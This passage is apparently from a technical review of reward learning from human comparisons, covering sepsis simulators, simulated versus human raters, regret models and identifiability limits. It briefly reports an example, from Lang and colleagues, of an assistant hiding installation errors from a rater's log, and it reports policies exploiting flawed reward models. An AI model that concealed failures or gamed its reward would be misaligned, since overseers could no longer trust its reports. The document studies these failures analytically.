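| Four-room maze | 53 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 | 25 ± 3 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 ± 8 | 50 ± 10 | 36 ± 3 |
| Simulated sepsis | 642 ± 72 | 225 ± 46 | 75 ± 11 |

In the toy problem, every recorded path passes through the same harmful state, so comparing two recorded paths reveals little about how bad that state is. Sim-OPRL can simulate a path that avoids the state and compare it with one that doesn't. Hospital records have the same weakness if nearly every patient with a condition received the same drug.

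For sepsis, imagined pairs reduced the number of comparisons by almost two thirds. If a clinician took five minutes over each pair, that would be about 19 hours of work instead of 54. Trying policies in the true environment took only 75 comparisons, a third as many as Sim-OPRL, but with real patients it would have required at least 150 people to undergo the treatments being compared. The figure of 75 is also somewhat uncertain, because Pace and colleagues describe asking the sepsis questions in batches of 100.

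According to the appendix on implementation, the preferences came from the true reward function of each environment, not from clinicians. For sepsis, that function gives +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies, so comparing two patients meant checking which of them had survived. That reward is simple enough to write by hand. The experiment is good evidence about which pairs to show, but it doesn't test whether doctors can judge them or whether their judgement would add anything to the survival figures.

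The "true environment" was also a simulator, with 1,440 possible patient states and three treatments that can be on or off: antibiotics, a drug that acts on blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies when three or more vital signs are abnormal. A near-optimal policy with 10% noise generated the records, which were 10,000 simulated stays of up to 20 steps.

These records are unusually helpful. With eight treatment combinations in each state, there are 11,520 possible pairs of state and treatment combination, so 200,000 recorded steps would give about 17 examples of each if they were evenly spread. They weren't, but the noise added some departures from the best treatment that had nothing to do with the patient's condition, whereas real doctors usually depart from their normal practice for a reason.

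### Treatments that are missing from the records

Pessimism protects patients from untested treatments, but it also prevents the program from discovering that one of them is better. Asking more questions about imagined patients doesn't help, because the missing information is about what the treatment does.

Poor records also increase the number of comparisons needed. With the simulated running robot, Sim-OPRL needed 50 comparisons when the records came from random behaviour, 36 when they came from a mediocre policy and 30 when they included expert behaviour. But in the toy problem, a fully optimal dataset repeated the same sequence of actions, which made both the dynamics and the reward hard to learn. A hospital where everyone follows the same protocol might have the same difficulty, even if the protocol is excellent.

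### When the simulator is wrong

The penalty in Sim-OPRL works only when the transition models disagree. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to patients who look sicker than their recorded readings suggest. More of those patients die, so the records make the drug look harmful. This problem, called *hidden confounding*, can also make a useless treatment look good if doctors reserve it for patients who were going to recover anyway. All five transition models learn from the same records, so they are likely to agree on such mistakes, and the penalty stays small.

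Pace's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Predictions, Policies, Rewards*, which includes Sim-OPRL, develops a separate way to measure this kind of uncertainty but leaves combining its methods into one system for future work. Pace also describes the thesis's simulations as often biased simplifications of real decisions and concludes that medical use would ultimately need a clinical trial. Testing the finished policy in the learned simulator can't replace that trial, because any simulator error that made the policy worse would also make it look better than it is in the test.

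### Patients who could not exist

An inaccurate simulator can also mislead the people answering the questions. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, give the example of a maze where one simulated route reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall and another takes seven steps around it. A person comparing them may choose the shorter one, and training then pushes the policy towards a route that is impossible.

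In medicine, the equivalent would be a simulated patient who recovers because the simulator includes a drug effect that doesn't exist. A doctor would be right to prefer recovery, but Sim-OPRL's reward model scores actions as well as states, so it might also learn to score giving the drug more highly.

One remedy, which Pace suggests, is to ask experts instead which of two trajectories is more likely. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested a version of this idea in mazes and puzzles. They used the Bradley-Terry formula but replaced each clip's total reward with the logarithm of its probability under the simulator, so answers about realism correct the simulator directly.

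Learning a simulator from scratch took around a million comparisons to reach an error similar to that of one learned from 1,000 observed transitions. That would take about 1,000 hours at the speed Christiano and colleagues estimated for their contractors. Repairing an existing simulator took far fewer comparisons. In mazes of 100 squares, 1,600 comparisons aimed at the most uncertain places raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the same number were spread evenly.

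A program that knew the true dynamics gave all of those answers. Bhamidipaty and colleagues expect people to do well at this because even infants know that objects don't pass through walls, but limit their claim to errors that obvious. If an imagined sepsis patient's blood pressure recovers an hour too soon, the error is less obvious, and even a specialist might miss it because real patients vary so much.

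## How real people's answers differ from simulated ones

The sepsis experiment, the maze repairs and most of the work on recorded behaviour used simulated teachers, which are programs that answer in a person's place. The simplest kind, an *oracle*, adds up the true reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total.

An oracle answers instantly and for free, so researchers can test many versions of an algorithm without recruiting anyone. They also know which reward produced the answers, so they can measure how much of it the finished policy earns. Nobody can look up a real person's reward, so a policy with a low score may have failed or may be doing what the person wanted. The drawback of an oracle is that it needs a reward someone has already written, and a task with a good written reward doesn't need comparisons.

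### Mistakes by design

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered perfect answers unrealistic and built a set of flawed simulated teachers for testing algorithms. Each one has a single flaw:

- one chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs often when two clips are close and rarely when one is far better
- one gives the wrong answer one time in ten, however easy the question
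- one has a short memory and gives more weight to the end of a clip
- one calls two clips equal when their totals are close
- one declines to answer when neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.

The teacher with a short memory multiplies the reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps by $\gamma^{H-t}$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In a 50-step clip, the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last. The teacher that errs one time in ten makes twice as many mistakes as Christiano and colleagues allowed for, because they assumed that 10% of answers would be random, and half of those would be right by chance.

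These flaws are assumed rather than measured in people, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each flaw on its own may not match real behaviour. All of the simulated teachers also base their answers on the programmer's reward, so none of them can represent a person who wants something different.

The tests still showed that an algorithm can work well with an oracle but badly with a teacher that gives wrong answers, as the two leading algorithms of the time often did. On one of the harder tasks, which involved a four-legged robot, the teachers that declared ties or skipped questions were more useful than the oracle.

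### Fifty people per question

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared an oracle's answers with a large crowd's. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. For each task, one policy learned from people's answers, one from the oracle's, and a third, for reference, directly from the true reward. The first two policies each received 1,000 labelled pairs, in ten rounds of 100. The last round came at step 190,000 of 500,000, so the remaining 62% of training used no new answers.

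Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded a pair if the most common answer was "cannot tell". In all, about 2,000 people gave some 280,000 answers.

The table gives each policy's *normalised return*, the reward it earned as a fraction of what the reference policy earned at the same stage. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Stage of training | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
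|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round of answers | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The first-round figures come from a separate test in which people and the oracle judged the same clips. People did better on all three tasks, though only slightly on running. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people often called a pair a tie, whereas the oracle never did. Early clips mostly show a robot flailing, but an oracle still picks one over the other because of a tiny difference in reward. A reward model trained on those choices learns distinctions that hardly matter. The B-Pref result with the four-legged robot is consistent with this explanation.

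People's majority answers matched the oracle's on 71% of the first-round pairs for standing, 75% for walking and only 58% for running. Yet the two running policies were almost equally good. A low match rate therefore doesn't mean people are bad teachers, especially since every tie they declared would have counted as a mismatch.

After the last round, the order reversed, as the policy that people had taught to stand barely improved while the oracle's rose to 0.96. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that experiments with simulated teachers are a reasonable guide to results with people only until the final round of answers. They tested one learning algorithm, so their study doesn't show whether the better of two algorithms with an oracle would also be better with people.

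### Why people fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues' explanation is that people can no longer tell behaviours apart once all of them are nearly good. An oracle can still detect that one walk earns 2% more reward than another, but the two look the same to a person. The reward model then learns little about the difference between good and excellent, so the policy gets no signal to improve further.

This is plausible, but some of Metcalf and colleagues' own results don't fit it. If people could no longer see any difference, they should have disagreed more or declared more ties. Instead, agreement among raters rose and ties became slightly less common. *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The researchers acknowledge that this suggests the questions were getting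 easier.

Standing is the hardest case for their explanation. In the later rounds, people agreed more about standing than about walking or running, yet they fell furthest behind the oracle on standing. People's agreement with the oracle fell at the end only for walking, and rose slightly for the other two tasks. Perhaps people shared an idea of good standing that differed from the programmer's reward, as has also happened in drone flight. The normalised return would then be low even if the robot stood just as people wanted. However, the robot that people taught to walk ended up running, with both feet off the ground at once, so they either missed this or didn't mind it.

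The gap opened after the answers had stopped, while the policies were training against fixed reward models. An eleventh round of answers might have corrected whatever went wrong, but the researchers didn't test this. They did test keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most. After one round, 100 such pairs gave normalised returns of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 pairs chosen at random. Only running improved, from 1.01 to 1.08, which was within the normal variation between runs.

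### When the last errors matter most

Reaching 80% of the best possible score is a decent result for a simulated walking robot, but a treatment policy that is right in only 80% of cases is dangerous. Most of the value of training that policy further would come from fixing the other 20%. If people's answers become less useful at that stage, studies with simulated teachers will overstate how good the final policy would be.

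Rare errors make this worse. Suppose the hospital delivery robot has learned to drive well but still passes dangerously close to a patient in one clip out of 200. Each question compares a pair of clips, so if the program picks clips at random and raters answer 5% of questions wrongly, a round of 100 questions will contain, on average, about one near miss and five wrong answers. Choosing questions cleverly can show people more near misses, but only if the reward models already disagree about them. An average score can also hide the problem, because a policy could reach 0.96 and still have the near misses.

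Metcalf and colleagues' crowd was also far larger than any hospital could provide. If fifty doctors judged each of the 225 pairs in the sepsis experiment, at five minutes per judgement, the work would take about 940 hours. A vote among fifty people removes most careless slips, so the crowd's late difficulties probably came from shared tastes or from pairs that divided people. A single doctor would have the same difficulties and also make careless slips.

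### What earlier studies found

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments compared people with oracles on a much smaller scale, using 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, on which people did clearly better. The instructions had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which was a useful hint for a robot learning to move. The programmer's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective.

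Something similar happened in the racing game Enduro, where a learner rarely overtakes another car by accident. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, so the learner could improve gradually. In most of the other video games, training on people's answers worked about as well as training on an oracle's, or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer answers from the oracle. However, each human result came from a single training run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks.

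Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, gave the learner demonstrations as well as comparisons in nine games. They report that their human raters made mistakes in 5% to 10% of answers. Adding mistakes to an oracle's answers at similar rates did little harm in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. They don't explain how they identified the human mistakes, and an answer that disagrees with the game's score could be a slip or could reflect a different idea of good play.

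Some of the worst results came when the raters' idea of good play differed from the game's scoring. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The reward model learned to reward hits, so the player could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the player learned to do very little. The instructions had told the raters to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

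Adding random errors to an oracle's answers wouldn't reproduce these failures, because the raters were consistent. Their preferences were also sensible, since a good Pong player does hit the ball and dying is usually bad. The failures came from treating those preferences as the reward itself.

### Total reward or good decisions

Researchers disagree about what people compare when they choose between two clips. The usual form of the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that they compare the total reward within each clip, called the *partial return* because it covers only part of a trajectory. The main alternative is that they compare each clip's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

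Write $V^{*}(s)$ for the average total reward that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^{*}(s,a)$ for the same total if the first action has to be $a$. The regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[\, V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{*}(s_t, a_t) \,\big].$$

Each term is the future reward lost by taking one action instead of the best one available, so it is zero if the action was the best. The regret model uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces $A$'s lead in total reward with $B$'s regret minus $A$'s.

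The two models can give opposite predictions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination and each coin can be collected once. In clip $A$, it drives three moves in the wrong direction and collects three coins. In clip $B$, it drives three moves towards the destination and collects no coins.

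The total rewards are 0 for $A$ and −3 for $B$, so the partial-return model gives a 95% chance that a person prefers $A$. But the vehicle in $A$ ends eight moves from its destination and can earn at most 42 more points, while the one in $B$ ends two moves away and can earn at most 48. Adding the points from each clip gives 42 for $A$ and 45 for $B$. The best possible total from the start was 45, so $A$ has a regret of 3 and $B$ has none. The regret model therefore gives a 95% chance that a person prefers $B$.

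A person who prefers $B$ is thinking about what will happen after the clip. If the program treats her choice as a comparison of total rewards, it will give points for the act of driving towards the destination. This closely resembles what happened in Pong, where hitting the ball is a good decision but earns no points.

The models also differ in how they treat luck. Suppose one doctor gives the right drug and the patient dies anyway, while another gives the wrong drug and the patient recovers. Under the regret model, people would prefer the first doctor, because regret depends on the decisions, not their outcomes. A third model, *change in expected return*, adds the reward in the clip to the reward expected after it ends, so it predicts a preference for the second. When each action has only one possible result, as in the basic driving game, this model and regret predict the same preferences.

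Evidence from people favours regret over partial return, at least in simple games like this one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran four experiments in which the same move always had the same result, each with a control group whose answers they did not try to influence. Predicting that people would choose the clip with the higher partial return was right for 49% to 60% of answers, depending on the group, while predicting that they would choose the one with the lower regret was right for 56% to 73%. Regret was the better predictor in every group, but it still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

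Researchers still usually assume partial return because it is much simpler to use. Assuming regret requires estimating what the best policy could achieve, and that estimate changes whenever the reward model does.

### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's answers closer to the model, rather than look for a model that fits people better. They first taught everyone the game's points system, so that the researchers knew what reward people should have in mind. They then tried three ways of influencing the answers: displaying each clip's partial return or regret next to it, training people to work out one of these quantities and choose by it, and changing the wording of the question. To encourage partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making". The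 control group for the rewording was simply asked which path they preferred.

The table shows the share of answers that agreed with the intended rule, first for the control group and then for the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | Aiming for partial return | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, then questions about the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
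| Training, then questions about a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward that the program is trying to learn. Training worked for both rules in the original game but only for partial return in the new one, perhaps because regret is tiring to calculate. People trained to use regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at the calculation. Rewording had a modest effect for partial return and none for regret. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, rewording no longer produced a significant shift towards the intended model.

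The learned rewards mostly improved too, meaning they led to near-optimal driving more often. The exception was training people to use partial return in the original game. Their answers followed the rule much more closely, but the rewards learned from those answers were worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the partial-return model. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding a point to every step raises both totals equally, so the answers can't show whether driving around loses points or earns them. In their conclusion, they still say that all the training led to better rewards.

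Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed the numbers. The researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, which removed 19 of 49 participants from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment. The results therefore describe only people who understood the game's simple points system.

One objection is that this changes people to suit the algorithm. The questions are meant to find out what people want, but someone trained to apply a rule may give the answer the rule produces instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change only how people turn their wishes into answers. Their position has some merit, because a vague question leaves each person to choose a rule, and without information about that rule, a program will misinterpret the answers. Making questions clearer is also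 normal practice in surveys.

But the participants' opinions give the objection some support. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to use partial return rated that rule 4.2 on average, while those trained to use regret rated theirs 6.3. So the partial-return group were often applying a rule they didn't fully accept. The researchers could check the results against the game's points system, which they had taught to the participants. Doctors have no such system, so nobody could tell from their answers whether training had changed what they were willing to say about a treatment.

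Partial return would be an especially awkward rule for a doctor. Suppose she compares two one-hour clips of sepsis treatment, and one patient's blood pressure looks better only because of a drug dose that she expects to cause harm the next day. She would naturally take that harm into account. If she were trained to use partial return, she would judge only what happened within the hour, and the program would have to learn about the harm from other clips. If she were trained to use regret, her answer would still reflect the harm, but she would have to judge how well the best possible treatment would have worked, which she may not know.

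## What comparisons alone cannot tell a system

More answers correct some of a reward model's mistakes, because careless errors average out and rare events, such as a near miss, eventually appear in a clip. Other gaps in what the model learns would remain even with unlimited answers, because people with different wishes can make exactly the same choices. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. A reward can be useful without being fully identifiable, as long as every version that fits the answers leads to the same behaviour.

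### No zero point

Suppose a doctor compares two courses of treatment of equal length, whose true values to her are 2 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, her choice depends only on the difference between the values, so she would pick the better treatment just as often if they were −10 and −12. The first two treatments might both be tolerable, while the second two might both be disasters that she would never allow. Even a thousand more comparisons of this kind wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

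The missing zero does no harm if the system has to choose one of the treatments. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding a constant to every total reward leaves the best policy the same. The missing zero matters when the system could also do nothing, stop early or call someone. If every route takes a delivery robot too close to a patient, the robot should wait for help, but a reward model fitted to pairs of routes can only rank the routes. The missing zero also matters for a safety rule that forbids anything scoring below a certain level, because the learned scale has no fixed point from which to measure that level.

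Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied the problem in language models that write several answers and return the one with the highest score. On a hard question, the highest-scoring answer may still be bad. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, presumably because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model overrates. Their remedy is to let raters reject every option, so that a score of zero marks an answer that a rater would be torn between accepting and rejecting. One dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, let raters mark both answers as invalid, but its developers dropped those pairs before training.

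### Rankings and gambles

Suppose a patient prefers full recovery to partial recovery, and partial recovery to no improvement. Give no improvement a value of 0, partial recovery a value of 1 and full recovery a value of $u$. A drug brings a partial recovery for certain. An operation gives an even chance of full recovery or no improvement, so its average value is $u/2$. If $u = 1.5$, the operation's average value is 0.75, less than the drug's 1, and she should take the drug. If $u = 10$, the operation's average value is 5, and she should have the operation. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so even error-free comparisons between the three outcomes can't settle the choice.

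A ranking gives the order of the options (*ordinal* information) but not how much better one is than another (*cardinal* information). A system needs cardinal information whenever its actions have uncertain results, as with nearly every treatment and every investment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) likewise concludes that even unlimited perfect comparisons of trajectories don't always reveal the best policy when the environment involves chance.

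One option is to have people compare the gambles directly. If the patient can't decide between a certain partial recovery and a 10% chance of full recovery, with no improvement otherwise, then $0.1u = 1$, so $u$ is 10. If she can't decide when the chance is two in three, $u$ is 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind reveal enough about the reward to find the best policy.

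The proof assumes that people weigh each outcome only by its probability, so that a 10% chance of recovery is worth exactly a tenth as much as a certain recovery. Many people don't treat small chances that way, and a patient who doubts the stated odds is judging a different gamble from the one described. The interface would also have to change, since an ordinary clip shows only what happened, not what else might have happened.

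### Reading strength from hesitation

The other reply is that people's inconsistent choices already contain the missing information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the patient would choose partial recovery over no improvement 73% of the time. She would choose full over partial recovery 62% of the time if $u = 1.5$, but more than 99.9% of the time if $u = 10$. With enough repeated questions, a program could work out $u$ from these frequencies. Noisy comparisons are therefore more informative than perfect ones, although Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

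A different formula can fit the same answers but lead to the opposite decision. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their values. Suppose people choose partial recovery over no improvement 80% of the time, full recovery over partial recovery 75% of the time, and full recovery over no improvement 92% of the time. The table shows the values each formula gives.

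| Formula | No improvement | Partial recovery | Full recovery | Even gamble on full recovery or no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (odds depend on the difference) | 0 | 1.39 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Ratio (odds depend on the ratio) | 1 | 4 | 12 | 6.5 |

Both formulas fit all three frequencies. The usual formula favours the drug, because 1.39 is more than 1.24, while the ratio formula favours the operation. More answers would only confirm the same three frequencies, so the system's builders have to choose between the formulas on other grounds.

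The builder also has to assume what people are judging, such as total reward or regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the training loss is incomplete until someone specifies how a reward turns into choices. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), rewards fitted to people's answers tended to lead to better behaviour when the program assumed people were judging regret, with p-values below 0.05 for four of the five ways of dividing the data.

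Large differences in quality are especially hard to measure from comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting a spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved text in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would rate the two improvements as equally important. Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers, which blurs the difference further because predicted agreement then cannot exceed 95%, however large the gap.

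Comparisons can measure a large gap in several steps. A chess rating can place a beginner far below a grandmaster without the two ever meeting, through a chain of players in between. Clips of intermediate quality could link very different clips in the same way, and they would also help with the problem that most datasets contain each pair only once. But a chain of comparisons still measures how easily people can tell the options apart, and people can easily see a spelling mistake that doesn't matter much.

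Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people directly how strong their preferences were. Five people judged more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers and said how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Giving an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. In one test, the same people also chose between pairs of models that differed on only three questions. Training on the amounts picked the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

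They then trained a full chatbot both ways, and the two versions produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each pair was weighted by the payment, the version trained on amounts led by 56.7% to 52.8%, but it did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style. Nobody actually paid, and the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person. That assumption seems reasonable for a better chatbot answer, but much less so for avoiding a stroke.

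### What unlimited answers leave open

Even when the assumed formula is right, many rewards fit the same answers. Take any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as immediate ones. This change is called *potential shaping*. With $\gamma = 1$, it could mean that a delivery robot gains 5 points on entering a lift and loses 5 on leaving it. The total for a complete trip stays the same, so people who compare complete trips can't reveal whether those points exist. They don't need to, because the best policy is the same with or without them.

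Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined. They assumed unlimited answers, a finite environment and a correct model of how people choose.

| What people compare | What stays undetermined | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for impossible events | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, with Bradley-Terry errors | Potential shaping, the zero point, and rewards for events the system can't reach | Yes |
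| Gambles between whole trajectories | The same, plus the overall scale | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, without errors | At least as much as for gambles, and possibly more | Not always, if chance is involved |

Allowing clips of any length works best, partly because that includes empty clips. Someone who compares a clip with an empty one is judging whether what happened was better than nothing, which sets the zero point. Most real studies use clips of equal length, which leave the zero point undetermined, as in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game.

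The "yes" entries apply only to the environment in which people made the comparisons. If they made them in a simulator where no patient can develop a certain complication, their answers don't constrain the reward for that complication. On a ward where it does occur, the reward model's score for it would depend on arbitrary details of training. Skalse and colleagues therefore say that nothing can guarantee good results in a new environment where very different states occur.

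### How much perfect rankings can cost

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons can always find the best language model. Zhao and colleagues ask how far short of the best such an algorithm can fall. They study *post-training*, the stage that shapes a language model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. In their simplified setting, the model already has $m$ strategies, and post-training only teaches it which one to use for each question. The algorithm can request any number of comparisons between the results of any two strategies on any question, and the rater makes no mistakes.

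If the model could recognise every question, rankings would be enough, because it could use the top-ranked strategy each time. They may not be enough when it has to treat different questions alike. In a medical version of their example, a system has to choose among three drugs for three equally common kinds of patient that it can't tell apart. Drug C is not the best choice for any of them, but it may be nearly as good as the best or barely useful.

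| Benefit | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C, if nearly as good | Drug C, if barely useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of patient | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second kind of patient | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Third kind of patient | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

The first two kinds of patient rank the drugs A, C, B, and the third kind ranks them B, C, A, however good drug C is. An algorithm given only these rankings must make the same choice whether drug C is very useful or barely useful. Standard preference learning works like an election in which each option gets a point for every rival it beats. Drug A gets 4 points, drug C gets 3 and drug B gets 2, so the system prescribes drug A and achieves 2, when drug C could have achieved 2.7. But an algorithm that always chose drug C would achieve only 0.3 if that drug were barely useful.

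The theorem extends this to any starting model and any algorithm. There is always some reward $u$ for which

$$\frac{\text{average reward of the best model available}}{\text{average reward of the model learned}} \;\ge\; c\sqrt{m},$$

where $c$ is a constant, provided that there are far more questions than strategies or internal categories. Four times as many strategies doubles the bound. The proof divides the questions into groups that would look alike to any model that post-training could produce, then picks a reward for which each group needs a different strategy.

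Hesitation doesn't always help. With the ratio formula, the bound grows in proportion to $m$ itself, because multiplying every value for one question by ten leaves all the odds unchanged. A system therefore can't tell from the answers that this question matters more than the others. Zhao and colleagues also drop a restriction that had kept the total value of each question the same, so the larger bound doesn't mean that hesitation makes things worse.

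This worst-case result proves that a bad reward exists for every algorithm, but not that hospitals or investors are likely to have one. It doesn't apply when hesitation follows the usual Bradley-Terry formula and the algorithm is given that formula, or when only success or failure matters and raters call two successes a tie. In robotics, people also compare clips that begin in different situations, whereas the rater in the theorem only compares responses to the same question. Zhao and colleagues add, citing an earlier result from voting theory, that a small number of direct ratings would keep the loss within a constant factor.

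The practical evidence is thin. In the experiment, Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google language model, stood in for a human rater on 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, each with two correct answers. It usually chose the direct answer over the one that included checking and self-correction. Checking is a compromise in the theorem's sense, because it wastes effort on most questions and helps on a few. The experiment doesn't show whether people would choose the same way.

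### Outcomes the rater can't see

All of these results assume that the rater sees everything relevant. In Lang and colleagues' model, she sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses whichever option she expects to be better. A standard algorithm treats her answers as judgements of what actually happened, so with unlimited comparisons it learns whatever policy looks best to her.

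Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy is worse than the best policy, it must have at least one of two faults compared with the best one. *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. *Overjustification* means that the policy sacrifices real results to keep her from underestimating it. The proof requires each situation to look the same every time it occurs. Neither definition involves an intention to deceive.

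In one example, an assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can send error messages somewhere she won't see them. If she rarely suspects this, a log without errors looks good to her, and training favours hiding them. More suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message, and a rater who suspects that the assistant skipped the job ends up rewarding long, unnecessary logs. A treatment policy could show both faults. It could give a drug that improves a patient's chart until discharge and causes harm a week later, or order needless scans to prove that the patient was fine.

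Knowing exactly what the rater believes solves only part of the problem. Suppose a doctor sees that a patient went home after three days and thinks there is a 90% chance that the patient is well and a 10% chance of readmission. If she values these outcomes at 10 and −10, she expects $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$. If she values them at 9 and −1, she also expects 8. Her answers about early discharge would be the same in both cases, even though readmission is ten times as bad under the first set of values. Lang and colleagues call the rewards that still fit after unlimited answers the *ambiguity*, and show that some of them can lead to very bad policies.

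They tested a corrected algorithm on four versions of the software examples, giving it the beliefs of a simulated rater. It found the best policy in three versions, while the standard algorithm found it in none, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. A real doctor's beliefs would be much harder to write down. Following patients for longer, or showing the doctor their later records, would remove some of the ambiguity that more comparisons of the same short clips would leave.

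### The right answers for the wrong reason

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen and checking its calibration and the behaviour it produces, rather than reading its raw score as a measure of quality. Checking the behaviour is essential because a reward model can pass the test on new comparisons and still be useless.

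Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robots, using 52,326 comparisons for each robot. A program labeled every comparison using the true reward. The table compares the resulting policies with ones trained directly on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
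|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to score the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. Both measures improve as the spoon approaches from the front. Once it passes the mouth, the signed difference keeps improving while the distance grows, so training rewarded moving the spoon behind the person's head. This behaviour averaged 277 points under the learned reward, compared with 124 for the policy that fed people properly, so the fault lay in the reward model and not in the training that followed.

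A reward model for sepsis treatment could learn a similar shortcut. Patients with sepsis often have dangerously low blood pressure, so in their records a higher reading usually goes with a better outcome. The model could learn that higher is always better and still predict nearly every comparison correctly. A policy trained on it could then raise a patient's blood pressure far above normal.

Accuracy was a poor guide even for choosing between reward models. When Tien and colleagues made the simulated teacher fallible, some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from fewer comparisons. Missing information did more damage. When the feeding robot's reward model had no data on the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded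 99% of the time without that data.

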